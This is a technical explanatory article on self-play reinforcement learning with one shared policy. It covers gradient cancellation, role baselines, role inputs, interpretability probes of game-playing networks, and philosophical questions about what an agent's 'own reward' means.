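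For the high card, ∇ log π is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. For the low card it is −1/0.4, or −2.5, because raising p makes the low card less likely. Whenever somebody wins, the winner showed the high card and the loser showed the low card.

When each seat uses its own return, the winner contributes 1 × 1.67 = 1.67 and the loser contributes −1 × −2.5 = 2.5, for a total of 4.17 whichever seat won. Both records shift the policy toward the high card, because making the low card less likely makes the high card more likely. Since 48% of games have a winner, the average over all games is 0.48 × 4.17 = 2, or a slope of 1 for each seat.

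If the program multiplied every action by seat 1's return, the total would be 1.67 − 2.5 = −0.83 when seat 1 wins and +0.83 when it loses. The two results are equally likely, so they average to zero, and individual games would move the weight only at random. If the program instead used the average of the two seats' returns, the weight wouldn't move at all, because that average is zero in every game.

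#### How training programs apply this

Li and colleagues define their training objective using the own-seat version. Each game produces two records, one of what each seat observed and did. For each record, the objective is that seat's expected return against a copy of the current policy, and the calculation treats the copy's move probabilities as constants. The program then adds the two seats' gradients.

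The opponent is constant only within this calculation. Once the program updates the weights, both sides use the new ones, unlike in play against a frozen earlier version.

OpenAI Five's training also credits each copy's actions with the rewards of the hero it controls. The rewards of all ten heroes add up to zero, but the update never uses their total. AlphaGo Zero chooses moves by search instead of the policy-gradient formula, but the search also picks each move to benefit the player whose turn it is.

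#### When the joint gradient is useful

In games that aren't zero-sum, the joint gradient can be worth following. Aghajohari and colleagues use it in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3.

In a single round, each copy cooperates with some probability. If one copy raises this probability by 0.1 and the other doesn't, the first copy's expected return falls by 0.1, so the own-seat gradient points towards defection. If both copies raise it by 0.1, each loses 0.1 from its own change but gains 0.2 from the other's. This is a net gain of 0.1 for each copy, so the joint gradient points towards cooperation. Which calculation a player should use against an exact copy of itself is a question for decision theory.

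Aghajohari and colleagues wanted agents that would cooperate with copies of themselves over repeated rounds. They mainly trained each agent against an opponent that was trained to maximize its own return. They added an update in which the agent played itself and one seat's return weighted the updates to both seats' actions. Agents trained without this addition didn't cooperate with copies of themselves.

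The same update would be useless for learning a symmetric zero-sum game, because the effects of the player's own change and the opponent's change on the player's payoff always cancel out. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains twice as much from the opponent's change as it loses from its own.

### Updating the same weights twice

*Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-play method that calculates both players' gradients from player 1's return. The method adds player 1's update to the weights and stores the result in a temporary variable. It then subtracts player 2's update, because anything that lowers player 1's return raises player 2's.

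In the example with one weight, at x = 1, player 1's return has a slope of 4 with respect to player 1's weight and −4 with respect to player 2's weight. With a step size of 0.05, the first update moves the shared weight from 1 to 1.2. Subtracting the second update, 0.05 × −4, then moves it to 1.4. Adding the second update instead would return the weight to 1.

Prajapat and colleagues mention another version in a footnote. The program makes two temporary copies of the weights, updates one for each player, and averages them. In the example, both copies move from 1 to 1.2, so the average is 1.2. The policy moves half as far but in the same direction.

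The full method of Prajapat and colleagues also includes a term for the interaction between the two players. Ordinary policy-gradient updates treat the opponent as fixed, although the opponent is about to change too. Prajapat and colleagues choose the two updates together, so that each is the best one given the other. This makes no difference in the example with one weight, because the best change for one player doesn't depend on the other's weight there, although it does in most real games.

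Prajapat and colleagues tested the self-play version on a simplified soccer game in which two players compete for a ball and try to carry it into each other's goal. The scorer gets +1 and the other player gets −1. When two copies of the trained policy played each other, each won about half the games. The self-play policy won slightly more often than it lost against a policy trained by the same method but with a separate network for each player. They think this is probably because the shared network could use the game's symmetry, since anything it learned as one player also applied when it played as the other. For ordinary policy-gradient training, sharing a network brought no clear improvement in this game.

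So sharing weights didn't prevent learning with either method. The evidence that sharing helps is weaker, since the slight advantage comes from one method and one small game.

### A case where the rewards do cancel

Opposite rewards cancel exactly if the program applies both of them to the same action. This happens in the GRPO setup mentioned earlier, from *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. Each game there is a table of numbers. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, then the row player receives the number where they meet and the column player loses it.

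The model reads the table and writes one answer that contains a strategy for each player. GRPO collects several answers to the same game, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, multiplies the gradient that makes that answer more likely.

Suppose the program scores each answer twice, once as the row player and once as the column player, and puts all the scores into one group. If two answers score 0.5 and −0.2 for the row player, they score −0.5 and 0.2 for the column player. The average of all four is exactly 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.38. The advantages are therefore:

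| Answer | As row player | As column player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.31 | −1.31 | 0 |
| Second | −0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

Each answer is a single piece of text with a single probability. GRPO makes the first answer more likely by some amount and then less likely by the same amount. These changes cancel in every batch of games, not just on average, so collecting more data wouldn't help.

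The proof covers a narrow case, in which the program scores the same text in both roles and puts both scores into the same group. It also leaves out the KL penalty, a common extra term that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself. The penalty can still change the weights, but it contains no information about how to play. The paper describes the result as a failure of one simple implementation and does not extend it to self-play with separate copies of the policy, or with groups that treat the roles differently.

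Most of the self-play systems described so far avoid the problem because each side takes its own actions, so the program can make one side's actions more likely and the other's less likely.

To solve this, the paper replaced the opposed rewards with a single reward for how close the model's pair of strategies came to an equilibrium, measured by how much the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. The model trained only on tables with two or three rows and columns. On new tables with five, its success rate rose from 2% to an average of 37%, counting the best of four answers. A model trained to imitate exact solutions reached 61%.

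### Separate baselines for each role

Liu and colleagues subtract a running average for each game and seat from the returns, a technique they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. Without it, their model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning before each move. Cancellation can't have caused this failure, because the technique doesn't change the average gradient.

#### What a baseline does

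Policy-gradient estimates are noisy, because good moves sometimes lose and bad moves sometimes win. A common remedy is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from the return before multiplying. The program then makes an action more likely if its return is above the baseline and less likely if its return is below it.

The baseline has no effect on the average gradient as long as it does not depend on the action it is applied to. The probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so any change in the weights that makes some actions more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. In the card game, the high card contributes 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 and the low card contributes 0.4 × −2.5 = −1. Multiplying both by the same baseline still gives a total of zero. Prajapat and colleagues prove this for games with two learning players.

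However, a baseline can greatly reduce the noise. Suppose a seat wins 90% of its games and loses the rest. Every return is +1 or −1, so the average squared return is 1. Subtracting the average return of 0.8 turns wins into 0.2 and losses into −1.8, and the average square falls to 0.36. The program now makes small changes after the expected wins and large ones after the rare losses.

#### Why each role needs its own

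Liu and colleagues keep a running average of returns for each of the two roles in their three games, six averages in total. After every game, they update the average to 95% of its old value plus 5% of the latest return, then subtract the new average from that return. The baseline therefore includes a little of the return it is meant to correct. This makes the result 0.95 times what the old average would have given, so the direction of the update stays the same.

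In randomly played noughts and crosses, X's average return is about 0.3 and O's is about −0.3. Subtracting these baselines makes a win count as 0.7 for X and 1.3 for O, and a loss as −1.3 for X and −0.7 for O. O gets more credit for winning because O wins less often.

Each role needs its own baseline because the game is zero-sum. If both roles shared one average as their baseline, each game would add a return and its exact opposite, so the average would stay close to zero and subtracting it would change almost nothing.

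#### What happened without them

Liu and colleagues compared training with these baselines to training with none. The results were very different:

| Measure | With role baselines | Without baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning text | Stable at about 1,300–1,500 characters | Fell from about 2,000 characters to almost zero |
| General reasoning benchmarks | Rose from 40% to 47% | Fell from 44% to 40% |
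| Size of the gradient | Stable at about 0.1 | Jumped around, then fell to almost zero after step 200 |

The model trained without baselines eventually wrote little more than its chosen move, such as the single word "bet". Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150, about when the reasoning disappeared. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse". They write in their results that it began within 100 training steps, but in their introduction that it began after 200.

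This isn't evidence that the opposed rewards cancelled. If they had, the average gradient would have been zero, and subtracting a baseline couldn't have changed that. The model without baselines also got better at the games at first, though more slowly. Its benchmark score probably rose at first too, since it fell from 44% and the other run started at 40%.

The gradient's fall to almost zero also has a simpler explanation. When a model writes nearly the same short answer every time, there are almost no alternatives for the formula to compare and make more or less likely. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that the model had settled into a degenerate way of playing.

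They blame the collapse on noisy gradients. This is plausible, because two methods with the same average gradient can produce different policies. Each update depends on a limited number of games, and a few misleading ones can change what the model writes in the next batch. Liu and colleagues' program also shrinks any gradient above a certain size, which affects a noisy method more often than a less noisy one.

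#### A second comparison

Li and colleagues provide further evidence that noise matters. They trained on 29 families of games with hundreds of variants, so the program played each variant only a few times. Liu and colleagues' method keeps a separate average for every variant and role, and these averages are unreliable when based on so few games.

Li and colleagues' alternative, CRAB, combines two estimates of a seat's expected return. One is the seat's average return in the other games of the same variant in the current batch. The other is a prediction based on the variant's rules, its size and the seat, which the program learns from all earlier games. In the main experiments, the program plays each variant five times and weights the two estimates equally. If a seat averaged 0.5 in the other four games and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how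 good the current position is for the player to move.

None of these numbers depends on the action that the program is judging, so CRAB leaves the average gradient unchanged too. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on the same games, starting from the same trained models. The scores are averages over 13 reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Before self-play | With Liu and colleagues' baselines | With CRAB |
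|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 62.5% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 70.3% | 72.0% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 47.9% | 47.3% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 65.4% |

With Liu and colleagues' baselines, two of the four models did slightly worse after self-play, and scores typically peaked within the first 40 steps. With CRAB, all four improved, although GLM gained only 0.3 points. The rewards were equally opposed in both cases, and only the baseline differed.

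## How does the network know which side it is on?

Two copies of a policy play the same way when they receive the same input, even if their rewards favor opposite moves. One set of weights can therefore play both sides well only if the input includes role information that identifies the side, or if the game looks the same from both sides, so that the same play suits both.

### Matching pennies without role information

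In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher gets +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite payoff.

If a policy playing matching pennies can't see which seat it occupies, it shows heads with the same probability, p, in both seats. The coins match with probability p² + (1 − p)² and differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The matcher's expected return is the difference, (2p − 1)². At p = 0.8, the coins match in 68% of games, so the matcher's expected return is 0.36 and the mismatcher's is −0.36.

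Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability a and the mismatcher shows heads with probability b. The matcher's return is (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so its own-seat gradient, the slope with respect to a, is 2(2b − 1), which is 1.2 when b is 0.8. The mismatcher's return is the negative of the matcher's, so its slope with respect to b is −2(2a − 1), which is −1.2 when a is 0.8. Against an opponent who mostly shows heads, the matcher therefore gains by showing heads more often, and the mismatcher gains by showing heads less often.

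But there is only one p to change, and the two slopes add up to zero, so learning stops with the mismatcher losing 0.36 per game. The average update is also zero at every other value of p, even at p = 1, where the mismatcher loses every game.

A single game can still move p in a random direction. When the coins match, both seats took the same action and received opposite returns, so their contributions cancel. When the coins differ, the contributions at p = 0.8 add up to either +6.25 or −6.25, with equal probability.

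A policy without role information could in principle play this game perfectly, because at equilibrium both seats show heads half the time, but training has no signal that leads there. In other games, no single probability works for both seats. For example, if the matcher loses 3 instead of 1 when it shows heads against tails, and the mismatcher gains 3, the equilibrium changes. The matcher then shows heads a third of the time and the mismatcher two thirds of the time, and the mismatcher gains an average of 1/3 per game.

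With a shared p, the two own-seat slopes in this version add up to −2 whatever p is. Training therefore lowers p until both copies always show tails and the mismatcher loses 1 in every game. At that point, the mismatcher would do better by showing heads, since its own slope is +2, but the matcher's slope of −4 outweighs it and keeps the shared p at 0.

### The same game with role information

With an added input that identifies the copy's seat, the network can learn a separate probability for each seat, so the two slopes no longer act on the same probability. The table uses the original game. Both seats start at 80% heads, and each probability moves by 0.1 times its own slope.

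| Updates | Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads | Matcher's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 92% | 68% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 0.02 |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 32% | −0.37 |

After three updates, the mismatcher has gone from losing to winning. The matcher's slope then turns negative, so the matcher starts to show tails more often, and the mismatcher has to respond again. Simple updates like these circle the equilibrium without settling on it, but each seat now responds to its own reward.

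Symmetric games don't need this extra input. In the earlier card game, where a high card beats a low one, both own-seat slopes were 1, so the same change helped both seats. A "player 1" or "player 2" label would add nothing, because the best play doesn't depend on the seat. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors.

Board games are more complicated, because a player has to know which pieces are its own. Sometimes the position shows this. In noughts and crosses, equal numbers of Xs and Os mean that it is X's turn, so a network could work out its side by counting. It would still have to learn every pattern twice, once for each symbol.

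### Three ways to supply role information

#### Rewriting the position

A program can avoid this double learning by describing every position from the viewpoint of the player to move. AlphaGo Zero does this with planes for the current player's stones and the opponent's stones. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero's input, in which the board is turned towards the current player and a plane is added for that player's colour.

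Chess has no komi, so a program can leave the colour out of the network's input. When Black is to move, the program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) swaps the colours of the pieces and reflects the board from top to bottom. With no colour plane, the network gets the same input for a position with Black to move and its mirror image with White to move. This is harmless because the same moves are good in both.

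AlphaZero's version removes less of the difference between the colours. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), it flips the board both vertically and horizontally for Black. The starting position isn't rotationally symmetric, so this puts Black's king where White's queen would stand, and the network could often tell from this alone which colour it is playing.

#### An explicit marker

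Rewriting the board from the current player's point of view is not enough if the rules treat the sides differently. AlphaGo Zero also needed an input plane showing which colour was to play, because of komi, the points White gets for moving second. Matching pennies has no board to rewrite. In OpenAI Five, a copy can identify its side from the input, which marks each unit as friendly or not.

*Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, 2026) applies AlphaZero's method to a much more lopsided game. Tablut is a historical Nordic board game in which 16 attackers try to capture a king while 8 defenders help him reach a corner. The network's input separates friendly from enemy pieces and has one plane for the king and another for the side to move.

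Lees and Matiisen also give the attacker and the defender separate output layers for choosing moves and forecasting the result. The two sides share most of the network's weights, and the program uses the output layers of whichever side is to move. This is a compromise between one shared policy and two separate ones, since an update for the attacker can't directly change the defender's output layers.

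Training was still unstable. Lees and Matiisen report that the network forgot how to play one role while learning the other, and that newer versions got worse against older ones. They stabilised training by rotating the board at random, keeping more old games as training data and playing 25% of games against earlier versions. Up to the 75th of 100 training rounds, the network won roughly 70–80% of its test games against earlier versions in either role. After that, its win rate rose to 86% as attacker and fell to 52% as defender.

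The rules may favour the attackers, or defending may be harder to learn. Lees and Matiisen didn't test which. They also didn't compare their split network with one with shared output layers, so their results don't show how much the split helped.

#### A system prompt

A program can use a sentence to tell a language model which player it is. Liu and colleagues put this information in a system prompt, which is text that the program places before the rest of the model's input. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did the same for three conversation games in *Breaking the Impasse*.

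In some conversational games, the network's input must include a player's private information as well as a player number. In one such game, each player has a secret word and loses by saying it, so the players try to trick each other into saying their words. In another, the players trade resources that each of them values differently. Two copies of the network can receive the same conversation and still need to say opposite things, because each has private information that the other lacks.

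Role information lets the policy learn to play both roles, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Wang and colleagues found that self-play on these games often reached a state where nearly every game ended the same way. Each role's return was then usually close to its average, so subtracting that average as a baseline left almost no learning signal for either role. In matching pennies without role information, by contrast, learning stopped because two strong signals cancelled.

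When training stalled, Wang and colleagues raised the baseline for the common result and lowered it for rare ones, which gives more credit to unusual games. In the trading game, a model with four billion weights trained this way averaged a 32% win rate against three fixed opponents, compared with 17% using Liu and colleagues' method.

### Do networks represent "mine" and "theirs"?

Researchers have looked inside game-playing networks to see whether they represent pieces by fixed colour or as "mine" and "yours". Much of this work started with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

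#### Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. Othello-GPT was trained to predict a legal next move from a sequence of moves, such as D3 followed by E3, without being shown the board. It did not learn by self-play. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so training did not favour moves that win.

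*Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained probes to test whether the network nevertheless kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate program, trained here to predict from the network's internal numbers whether each square is black, white or empty. If it succeeds on new games, those numbers contain the information. Probes with a hidden layer worked well, but linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, did much worse.

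Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. On Black's turns, they labelled black discs "mine" and white discs "yours", and on White's turns they did the reverse. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly:

| Type of probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
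| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The network's internal numbers therefore describe the board relative to the player to move. This also explains why the original linear probes failed. A disc that counts as "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's turns. To recover its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is in a way that a weighted sum can't.

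A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the internal numbers directly. They added the "mine" direction for a square to turn the opponent's disc there into the current player's, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the change, so the network was using this description of the board to choose moves.

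A later paper, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), supports the result. It removed the directions that the probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so that layer held no second copy of the information that a linear probe could read.

Chess-playing language models show the same pattern. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on these models succeed when the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" but fail when they are labeled "white" and "black".

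A network can learn to represent pieces as "mine" without being rewarded for winning. This probably helps Othello-GPT because the same rule for legal moves applies to both colours when the board is described from the mover's side.

#### Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero's method, and its networks learn from self-play games. Its input already distinguishes "mine" from "theirs", so it isn't a clean test of whether self-play produces that distinction. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) points out that the program labels pieces as the player's or the opponent's and turns the board to match, so the network doesn't have to learn the symmetry between White and Black. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design, which also flips the board towards the side to move. *UniMaia*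 (2026) lists a further input that indicates whether Black is to move, so the network could recover the fixed colours if they were useful.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a Leela network's calculations into thousands of simpler components, called features, and worked out what made some of them active. In the first layer, one feature responds to the pawns of the player to move and another to the opponent's knights, which is mostly information already in the input. In the last layer, one feature tends to be active when the network predicts a very good result for the player to move, and another when it predicts a very bad one. None of the 21 features in their published list refers to White or Black, although the list is only a selection.

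Lin and colleagues also tested whether such features affect the choice of move. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, and the network gives this move a probability of 29%. One feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. The rook doesn't defend this pawn, but when the researchers switched the feature on at the pawn's square, the probability of the capture fell to 9%. The network gives a move a lower probability when this feature marks the target square as defended by the opponent, as we would expect from a policy that plays for the side to move.

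But the side to move changes every turn. If White is winning easily, the feature for a good result should be active on White's turns and the feature for a bad result on Black's. These features work like the word "I", which refers to a different person depending on who says it. They connect each copy's calculations to the side it is playing, but they don't single out White or Black as the side the weights favour.

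#### Having the information and acting on it

A network can correctly represent what is good for the side to move and still choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied chess puzzles with one clearly winning move. For each layer of a Leela network, they read off the move it would choose if its calculation stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but chose a different one at the end.

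In 97% of these puzzles, the network gave the current player a better chance of winning after the correct move it had dropped than after the move it chose. Many of the correct moves were sacrifices, and the network's later layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal numbers away from this preference, it chose the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The network made these mistakes without search, and in normal use Leela's search corrects many of them.

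Similar evidence exists for language models, though not from self-play. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small models to find the best move in noughts and crosses, with rewards based on an exhaustive analysis of the game. The models clearly represented whose turn it was, even before this training, but the prompt contained that information. They only weakly represented strategic ideas, such as the need to block a threat.

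Nagar and Tan also showed the models boards that can't occur in a legal game. Probes could tell these from legal boards perfectly at every layer, yet the models kept choosing moves as they would on a legal board. A probe that finds "I am playing O" in a language model would likewise not show whether the model plays to make O win. To test that, we would have to change the role information and see whether the moves change to suit the other side.

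## What can "the agent's own reward" mean when its copies' rewards are opposed?

Sutton and Barto's definition gives an agent one aim, to collect as much total reward as possible. When one policy plays both X and O, "its total reward" could mean at least five things:

- the seat return, which is the return of whichever seat a copy occupies in the current game
- the sum of the returns of all the copies in the game
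- the average over seats, which is the return the policy can expect before anyone knows which seat it will get
- the new-against-old return, which is what the updated weights score against the weights they replaced
- nothing, because rewards are only signals that shape the weights

For each possible meaning of "the agent's own reward", we can ask whether it picks out a definite number, whether that number changes when the policy changes, and whether we can use it to predict what training produces.

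In the earlier card game, a high card beats a low one, and the policy's only weight is p, the probability of showing the high card. If a player shows it with probability a and its opponent shows it with probability b, the player's expected return is a − b. Suppose an update raises p from 0.6 to 0.7.

| Meaning | Value after the update | Definite number? | Changes with the policy? | Predicts training? |
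|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat return | 0.1 for a copy that changes alone | Once we name the seat | Yes, if the opponent's play stays fixed | Yes, if the input shows the seat |
| Sum over copies | 0, as before | Yes | No | No |
| Average over seats | 0, as before | Yes | No | No |
| New against old | 0.1 | Once we name the old version | Yes | Yes, one small update at a time |
| Nothing | None | There is nothing to define | There is nothing to compare | It gives each update, but no summary of the result |

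### Two totals that never change

The copies' rewards sum to zero for both a beginner and an expert, so the sum can't rank one above the other. The designers' choice of rewards determines whether the sum is constant. In Dota 2, it is constant only because OpenAI subtracted each team's rewards from the other's. AlphaStar's extra rewards for following human strategies don't cancel, so when a main agent plays itself, the sum can vary with how closely the two copies follow their assigned strategies. That is a poor measure of how well they play.

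The average over seats is also zero, even in a game that favours one side. With random play at noughts and crosses, X's average return is about 0.3 and O's is about −0.3, so a policy that is equally likely to play either seat averages 0. Unequal chances would let the average vary, but a higher average would not necessarily mean better play. If the policy played X in 60% of its games against itself, random play would give an average of 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. The policy could raise this to 0.2 by always winning as X and always losing as O.

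A player who doesn't yet know its seat should prefer a good strategy to a bad one if the opponent's strategy stays the same whatever the player chooses. But when the policy plays itself, choosing a better strategy also gives that strategy to the opponent. If we hold the opponent fixed, the average over seats becomes the new-against-old return, which no longer measures the policy against itself.

### New weights against old weights

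Let V₁ and V₂ be the expected returns of seats 1 and 2, with the weights for seat 1 written first. If new weights θ′ play old weights θ equally often in each seat, their average return is:

N(θ′, θ) = ½[V₁(θ′, θ) + V₂(θ, θ′)]

N is zero when the two sets of weights are the same. At that point, its gradient with respect to θ′ is half the sum of the two own-seat gradients. Adding the two seats' gradients, as Li and colleagues do, therefore moves the weights in the direction that most improves their score against the current version. AlphaGo Zero made this comparison directly by playing test games between new weights and the best earlier ones.

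The seat return and the new-against-old return usually predict the same update, but they predict different updates when the input doesn't show the seat. In the earlier variant of matching pennies where the matcher could lose 3, training without role information led both copies to show tails every time. The mismatcher would have done better with heads, so it would have switched if each copy's play followed its own seat return. The new-against-old return correctly predicts that both copies end up showing tails. If the old weights show heads with probability p and the new ones with probability q, the new weights score p − q on average across the two seats. A version that shows heads less often therefore always beats the previous one, until the policy never shows heads.

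However, a policy's returns against its previous versions don't add up to a measure of overall progress. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy always plays rock, and successive updates switch it to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each new version scores +1 against the one before it, for a total of 3, but the policy is back where it started. The return against the previous version therefore describes only a single step of training. Overall progress has to be measured in other ways, such as by skill ratings or the return a policy can guarantee against any opponent.

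No copy receives the new-against-old return in pure self-play either, because the old weights are no longer in the game when the new ones play. Each copy receives only the return of its own seat.

### "My return" works like the word "I"

The rule "raise my return" is the same in both seats, but "my return" refers to X's return in one and O's in the other. Philosophers call words like "my", "I", "here" and "now" indexicals because their reference depends on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* introduces self-locating beliefs as states that are difficult or impossible to describe without such words.

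In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with a torn sack. He believed from the start that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess" and fixed the sack in his own cart. Replacing "I" with his name would no longer explain why he stopped, because believing that John Perry was making a mess would have made him stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

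Perry's solution is to separate a belief state from what a person believes by being in it. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads each of them to check a cart. But their beliefs differ, because each is about a different shopper. We can extend this distinction to aims. Two copies that both follow "make my side win" would be in the same kind of state, but one would aim for X to win and the other for O to win.

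Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, explains such cases differently. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Neither knows which of the two he is, so what they lack must be something other than a fact about the world. Lewis concludes that the object of a belief or a desire is a property, such as living on the tallest mountain, that people ascribe to themselves or want to have.

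His example about desire closely resembles self-play. Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in a library. Some possible worlds contain both people who escape and people who don't, and Lingens can't tell which of them he would be. He would be glad to live in such a world if he were one of those who escape and sorry if he weren't, so he neither likes nor dislikes the world as a whole. A finished game between two copies likewise contains a winner and a loser. Summing over the copies gives every such game the same score, while the seat return distinguishes the winner's position from the loser's.

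On Lewis's account, both copies aim at the same thing, being the winner, but only one can achieve it. On Perry's account, the copies are in the same state but aim at different things because they play different sides. Either way, one set of weights can produce opposed play without containing a contradiction.

A copy can also be wrong about its seat. Lewis discusses Heimson, a madman who believes he is David Hume. Heimson could be in exactly the same state of mind as Hume, yet only Hume would be right. We could create a similar error by giving the copy in O's seat the prompt for X. If the policy plays for whichever side the prompt names, the copy will look for moves that help X and so lower the return for its own seat.

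#### Could we do without the indexical?

Some philosophers think that indexicals such as "my" are never essential. Two of them, Cappelen and Dever, deny that any attitude is irreducibly self-locating, and De Ponte discusses Perry's response to them. A sceptic could replace "make my side win" with two impersonal rules: when playing X, make X win, and when playing O, make O win. This works if the policy's input identifies which side it is playing.

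The chess program described earlier leaves colour out of the input, so its network can't follow one rule for White and another for Black. It can still play for the side to move, which is a relative description because the side to move changes every turn. The indexical rule is therefore the only one of the two that the network could follow.

### The copy, the weights or the training process

We have not yet said what we mean by "the agent". It could be a copy, a set of weights or a training process, and a different reward fits each.

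| Possible agent | Reward that fits it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Seat return | It lasts for one game and learns nothing by itself |
| The weights | New-against-old return | The number depends on which old version we choose |
| The training process | Both seats' returns, used separately | The two add up to zero, so there is no total to maximise |

The usual theory treats the player, the learner and the owner of the reward as the same thing. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, describe its standard model as a list of agents, each with its own actions and reward function. They use "self-play" for any setting in which all agents adopt the same learning procedure, so each agent could still have its own weights.

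Shoham and colleagues argue that researchers in this field pursue five aims without saying which. Some use learning to compute properties of a game, such as an equilibrium. Others want to describe how people and animals learn, to find learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another, to coordinate a team, or to design one agent that earns a high reward among other agents.

The meaning of "own reward" depends on the aim. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to compute an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's past moves. The two players are steps in a calculation, so it doesn't matter which one's reward counts as the agent's own, as long as the calculation finds the equilibrium. When the aim is to design a successful agent, Shoham and colleagues judge the agent by its reward against a chosen class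 of opponents and don't treat reaching an equilibrium as an end in itself.

AlphaGo Zero fits both descriptions at different times. Its training resembles a calculation with two sides. When the finished program plays someone else, it plays only one side and has one return, so it is clear which reward is its own.

#### An agent as something that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on the right 90% of the time. Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. If the mouse learns of this and starts going left, its choice depends on the consequences, so it counts as an agent.

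A thermostat fails this test. If we rewire the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will switch it on and off just as before. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning: the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't. Suppose we change the rules of noughts and crosses so that three in a row loses. Training again would produce a policy that avoids three in a row in both seats, but a network trained on the old rules, with its weights fixed, would keep completing rows. Some trained policies may be exceptions. A language model could adapt if its prompt explained the new rule, and a program that searches ahead could adapt in part if its search scored finished games by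 the new rule.

Their method can also count agents by checking which decisions respond to which rewards. In self-play, the count depends on how we record the score. If we use separate variables for X's return and O's return, and the policy has role information, each seat's play responds to its own variable and the method counts two agents. If we record only X's return, X's play responds by raising it and O's play by lowering it. The method would then count both players as one agent, because it groups decisions that respond to the same variable, regardless of direction.

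Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem when their method treated a human and a robot that share a utility as one agent, which they call incorrect. They also accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises their method for a related arbitrariness, because it finds an agent in one version of a causal model but not in essentially the same model without the extra variables for how each choice is made. The paper replaces this yes-or-no test with a continuous measure of goal-directedness.

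#### An agent as something with the right history

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about trained policies. On his account, whether a system has goals depends on how it came to act as it does. A heart has a function but no goal. An image classifier learns, but its answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next. A reinforcement learner's outputs do affect its later inputs, and training selects outputs for what they contribute to reward over a whole episode. Butlin counts it as an agent with a goal, even after engineers freeze its weights, because its training still explains its outputs.

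A policy trained by self-play on noughts and crosses seems to meet Butlin's conditions. It opens in the centre because this move helped X win several turns later. One round of matching pennies doesn't meet them, because a player's choice has no later input to affect. Othello-GPT wouldn't meet them either, although it represents discs as "mine" and "yours", because it learned only to predict moves in random games. So a network can represent a side without having the goal of winning for that side.

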